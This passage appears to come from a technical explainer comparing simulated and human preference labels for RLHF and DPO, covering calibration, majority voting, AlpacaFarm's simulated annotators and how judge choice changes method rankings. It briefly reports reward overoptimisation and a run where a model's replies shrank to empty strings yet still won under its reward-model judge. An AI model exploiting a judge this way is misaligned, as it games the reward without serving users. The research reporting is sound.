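Finally, it should give the KL from the reference policy, preferably at several points during training. Feng and colleagues measured reward and KL every 50 steps. At the end of their online runs, ordinary sampling and PILAF had similar rewards, −4.96 and −4.88, but their KLs were 21.5 and 15.4.

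## How simulated labels compare with human ones

Simulated preference labels replace labels from people, who often disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Deterministic labels leave out this variation. Sampled labels include some, but a formula generates it, so it resembles human variation only if the formula's probabilities match how often people choose each response.

### A 60/40 split

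Suppose that 60% of people choose a detailed answer to some question and 40% choose a brief one. Each person could have a settled taste, or everyone could be equally undecided and pick the detailed answer six times in ten. Asking each person once would give the same totals either way. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, because people with settled tastes would always repeat their answer, while undecided people would repeat it only 52% of the time.

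The Bradley-Terry model describes how often people prefer each answer, but not why. Lambert's explanation is that the model treats observed preferences as noisy reflections of each item's underlying strength. That interpretation fits people who are undecided, but if tastes are settled, the 40% who prefer the brief answer aren't making mistakes.

If 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a brief one, a reward model that fits them exactly has a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers. Deterministic labels then mark the detailed answer as preferred every time. The minority's preference disappears from the data, and DPO trains towards a policy that never gives the brief answer.

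With sampling at T = 1, the brief answer is labelled as preferred 40% of the time. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the target policy gives the brief answer 40% of the time at β = 1, 31% at β = 0.5 and less than 2% at β = 0.1. Sampling therefore keeps the minority view in the data, but a small β can still remove almost all of it from the policy. Soft labels lead to the same target policy.

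Matching the population's shares isn't obviously the right aim. If 60% of users consistently prefer the detailed answer and the rest consistently prefer the other one, a policy that gives the detailed answer 60% of the time gives a random user their preferred answer 52% of the time. Always giving the detailed answer raises that to 60%, but the other 40% of users don't get the answer they prefer, and if the same people are in the minority on every prompt, they never will.

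Neither deterministic nor sampled labelling reproduces the choices of a person who consistently prefers brief answers. If the reward model gives the brief answer a 40% chance of being preferred on each of ten prompts, that person would still choose it all ten times. Deterministic labels would never favour it, and independently sampled labels would favour it all ten times with a probability of only about 1 in 10,000.

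### Calibration against human choices

When a calibrated reward model predicts a 70% chance that the first response wins, people choose that response 70% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score cannot be read as a probability, and that applications that need reliable confidence require an extra calibration step.

For sampled labels, that step can be choosing the label temperature. Ordinary preference data with one vote per pair are enough for a basic check. A developer could collect human comparisons in which the reward gap is close to 1, where the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If they chose it only 62% of the time, a label temperature of about 2 would make the prediction match.

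Predictions that are calibrated on average can still be wrong individually. For example, a prediction of 70% is calibrated if half the pairs that receive it are about code, where people choose the first response 80% of the time, and half are conversations, where they choose it 60% of the time. Labels sampled at 70% would overstate the preference in the conversations. A developer who trained only on conversations would have a miscalibrated labeller, even though the reward model hadn't changed.

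*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) treats this problem more generally. It defines calibration relative to a particular population of people and notes that even a calibrated judge can bias a reward model trained on its labels if the judge's errors correlate with the features the reward model uses. Selecting which pairs to label can also introduce a bias that was absent from the full set.

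In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four responses to each prompt. They converted the scores into each response's probability of being the best, using a formula that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. For the toy scores of 3, 2 and 0, the formula gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. They then sorted the predictions into bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with how often the predictions were right.

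Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in the last two categories can make the whole answer wrong, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

These measurements don't establish that sampled labels would reproduce human disagreement, however, because RewardBench 2 questions have correct answers, unlike the 60/40 question. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 1 would be perfectly calibrated on the benchmark but could still be badly overconfident about questions of taste. Thies and colleagues also leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

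Another of their experiments suggests that a reward model's form may limit its calibration. On two datasets of rankings, about films and politics, models that predicted each pairwise comparison separately were the best calibrated on pairs. Calibration was poor once those predictions were converted into one score per item. Reward models also give each response one score, so more data alone may not make their probabilities match people's choices.

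A developer could instead use several reward models. Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Halpern and colleagues train a set of reward functions whose combined predictions match the distribution of annotators' preferences. If each function represented a group with similar tastes, a developer could pick one at random and use it to label ten prompts in a row. The labels would then reflect consistent individual tastes, such as always preferring brief answers, and still match the overall share of annotators who prefer each response.

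### A human crowd against a synthetic labeller

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared deterministic labels with human ones directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk and run. These tasks have a built-in reward, as in the earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, and involve no language. Unlike DPO, the training method fits a reward model to the labels and then trains a policy on it.

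Metcalf and colleagues had fifty people compare each pair of clips. Each person could choose either clip, call it a tie, or say they couldn't tell. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and discarded pairs for which most people couldn't tell. The synthetic labeller always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward. Each policy learned from 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds over the first 190,000 of its 500,000 training steps.

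Majority voting removes most of the variation between people. If opinion is split 60/40 and nobody calls a tie, a majority of 50 voters favours the larger side about 90% of the time. The human labels in this study are therefore much closer to deterministic labels than to one randomly chosen person's view.

The table gives each policy's built-in reward as a share of what a policy trained directly on that reward earned. The first two rows come from a separate test in which both labellers judged the same first-round clips and training ran for another 20,000 steps. The other rows are averages over the main runs.

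| Stage and labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only, human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| First round only, synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human labels did better after the first round, but those trained on synthetic labels did better at the end. The policies could perform similarly even when the labellers often disagreed. In the first round, the human and synthetic labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking and 58% for running, yet the policies differed by 0.18 on walking and only 0.05 on running.

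Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage of human labels to ties. At that stage the robot moved almost at random, and people often had no preference between two clips. The synthetic labeller recorded a tie only if the rewards were exactly equal, which never happened, so it turned even tiny differences in reward into firm preferences. Training treated a human tie as a soft label of 0.5, so the result may be evidence against deterministic labels on near-ties. Soft synthetic labels would have tested this, because they would have weakened the preferences on near-ties without changing the reward function.

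The late result is harder to interpret. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide a policy once it is close to the right behaviour. But after the first round, the two labellers judged clips from different policies. The same reward function also produced both the synthetic labels and the final score, which gave those labels an advantage.

Agreement among the 50 people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from about 0.1 in the first round of training to 0.45 in the last, just as the human-labelled policies began to fall behind. People can agree with one another and still give labels that train a policy poorly. In an example from the walking task, the policy trained on human labels ran, with both feet off the ground.

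Keeping only the pairs people agreed on most didn't help much either. Metcalf and colleagues retrained separately on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, and the 100 with the lowest agreement. The high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones on standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and slightly better on running (1.08 against 1.01), though the running difference was within one standard deviation. The low-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks.

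Filtering out pairs with uncertain labels helped in Gao, Alon and Metzler's T5 experiments on summarisation and dialogue. Each label in those experiments was a single noisy draw, so the filter removed many wrong labels. A majority vote over 50 draws already corrects most such errors, so discarding uncertain pairs may mainly reduce the variety of the data.

### Simulated annotators that disagree

For language tasks, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated annotators that are meant to vary as people do. The 13 annotators were made by prompting three OpenAI models, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, in different ways. Some prompts included more examples than others, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. Choosing among the 13 imitates disagreement between people. For training, *AlpacaFarm* also flips 25% of the labels at random to imitate one person's inconsistency.

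Choosing among the 13 annotators works somewhat like sampling a label, because they are likely to split more evenly when two responses are close in quality. The label flips don't depend on quality.

Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The simulated annotators also shared some human biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%.

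The 66% figure means that a single person disagrees with a majority of three 34% of the time. Because a majority of three is itself unreliable, a single person probably disagrees with the majority of all people less often, and would do so about 26% of the time if every pair were equally contested. Labels sampled at T = 1 from Gao and colleagues' reward models would contradict the models' rankings on about 21% of summary pairs and 29% of dialogue pairs. The human and sampled rates thus seem broadly similar, but the comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the human figure comes from 16 crowdworkers in 2023.

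Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators without label flips, 0.43 for the same annotators with flips, and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

They then trained reward models on labels from each source and optimised policies against them. With human labels, and with simulated labels that included flips, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt it never fell. A researcher using only that prompt would have concluded, contrary to the human results, that drawing 1,024 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one was much better than reinforcement learning.

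A further test separated the effect of random label flips from that of differences between annotators. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt's labels was enough to produce overoptimisation, but the 13 annotators didn't produce it without flips.

Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to produce overoptimisation, which makes the test less independent. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest rate at which overoptimisation appeared. They also ran these tests on methods that optimise against a separate reward model. DPO appears in *AlpacaFarm* only with simulated labels, so the results don't show whether overoptimisation in DPO depends on label noise in the same way.

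More realistic labels didn't produce a better model. The next table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003. The last three models were trained with the same reinforcement learning method.

| Training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human crowdworkers | 55% |

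Human labels did best, although they varied far more than GPT-4's. Crowdworkers also judged the answers, and this favoured the model trained on their labels. But comparison with the second row suggests that the kind of variation matters as well as the amount. If human disagreement is concentrated on close pairs, it does less harm than random flips, because those also reverse labels on clear pairs.

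The simulation worked well for comparing training methods. Across the 11 models that Dubois and colleagues compared, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The best training settings transferred less well. Dubois and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, and they explain that suitable values depend on when training stops and on the scale of the learned reward model's scores. Simulated labels can therefore identify a good method while giving the wrong value of β for human data.

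### When the judge changes

A ranking of methods can also change with the labeller. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose which responses to label during online DPO, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. They formally define each label as a random draw, but in most of their experiments a Skywork reward model labelled the pairs deterministically. They acknowledge that this labeller doesn't capture the possible randomness of human choice.

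Two of the methods were active preference learning (APL), which selects pairs that it predicts will be informative, and exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which changes the DPO loss to encourage unfamiliar responses. With Skywork labels, APL learned much faster than ordinary online DPO at the smallest size, but had almost no advantage at the largest. XPO gave a small final gain at the smallest size and fell behind at the others.

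Liu and colleagues then replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini, prompted to choose the better summary. The learning curves became noisier, and APL and XPO swapped places in the ranking. XPO finished ahead of ordinary online DPO, while APL learned quickly at first but finished behind it. SEA, the method Liu and colleagues proposed, came first with both labellers.

The paper suggests randomness as a possible cause of the noisier curves. But GPT-4o-mini also has different preferences from the Skywork model, and either the randomness or the preferences could have reversed the ranking. Sampling labels from the Skywork scores would have changed only the randomness. Asking GPT-4o-mini about each pair several times and taking the majority answer would have removed most of its randomness while keeping its preferences.

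A later study with more judges, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found some of the same dependence. It compared a version of APL with random selection in online DPO. The labellers were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the result. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's win rates over the starting model on harmlessness prompts, and its change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

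| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |

APL and random selection had almost the same win rate under three of the judges, but random selection led by almost 19 points under GPT-5-mini. The pattern was similar for the paper's other models and datasets. With reward models as judges, APL had the higher win rate in 10 of 21 comparisons, many of them well within the variation between training seeds. With GPT-5 judges, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons.

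Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little over random selection. That conclusion holds for every judge, though the size of the difference varies between judges. In both studies, APL did worse when a prompted language model replaced a reward model, but with so few comparisons this may be a coincidence. Neither study varied the labelling rule.

The judge also affected how much general ability the models lost. On the harmlessness prompts, DeBERTa, the weakest judge, gave Qwen3-1.7B its highest win rates and its largest drops in accuracy. But on UltraFeedback prompts, the same model gained accuracy with DeBERTa and lost more than 9 points on average with Skywork, though the Skywork results varied widely between training seeds. In a Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the responses grew shorter until, by step 500, all 16 test responses were empty. The win rate under Beaver was still above 70%, though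 people would be unlikely to prefer blank replies that often. Sampling the labels wouldn't have corrected this, because labels drawn from Beaver's scores would still favour empty responses whenever Beaver scored them higher.
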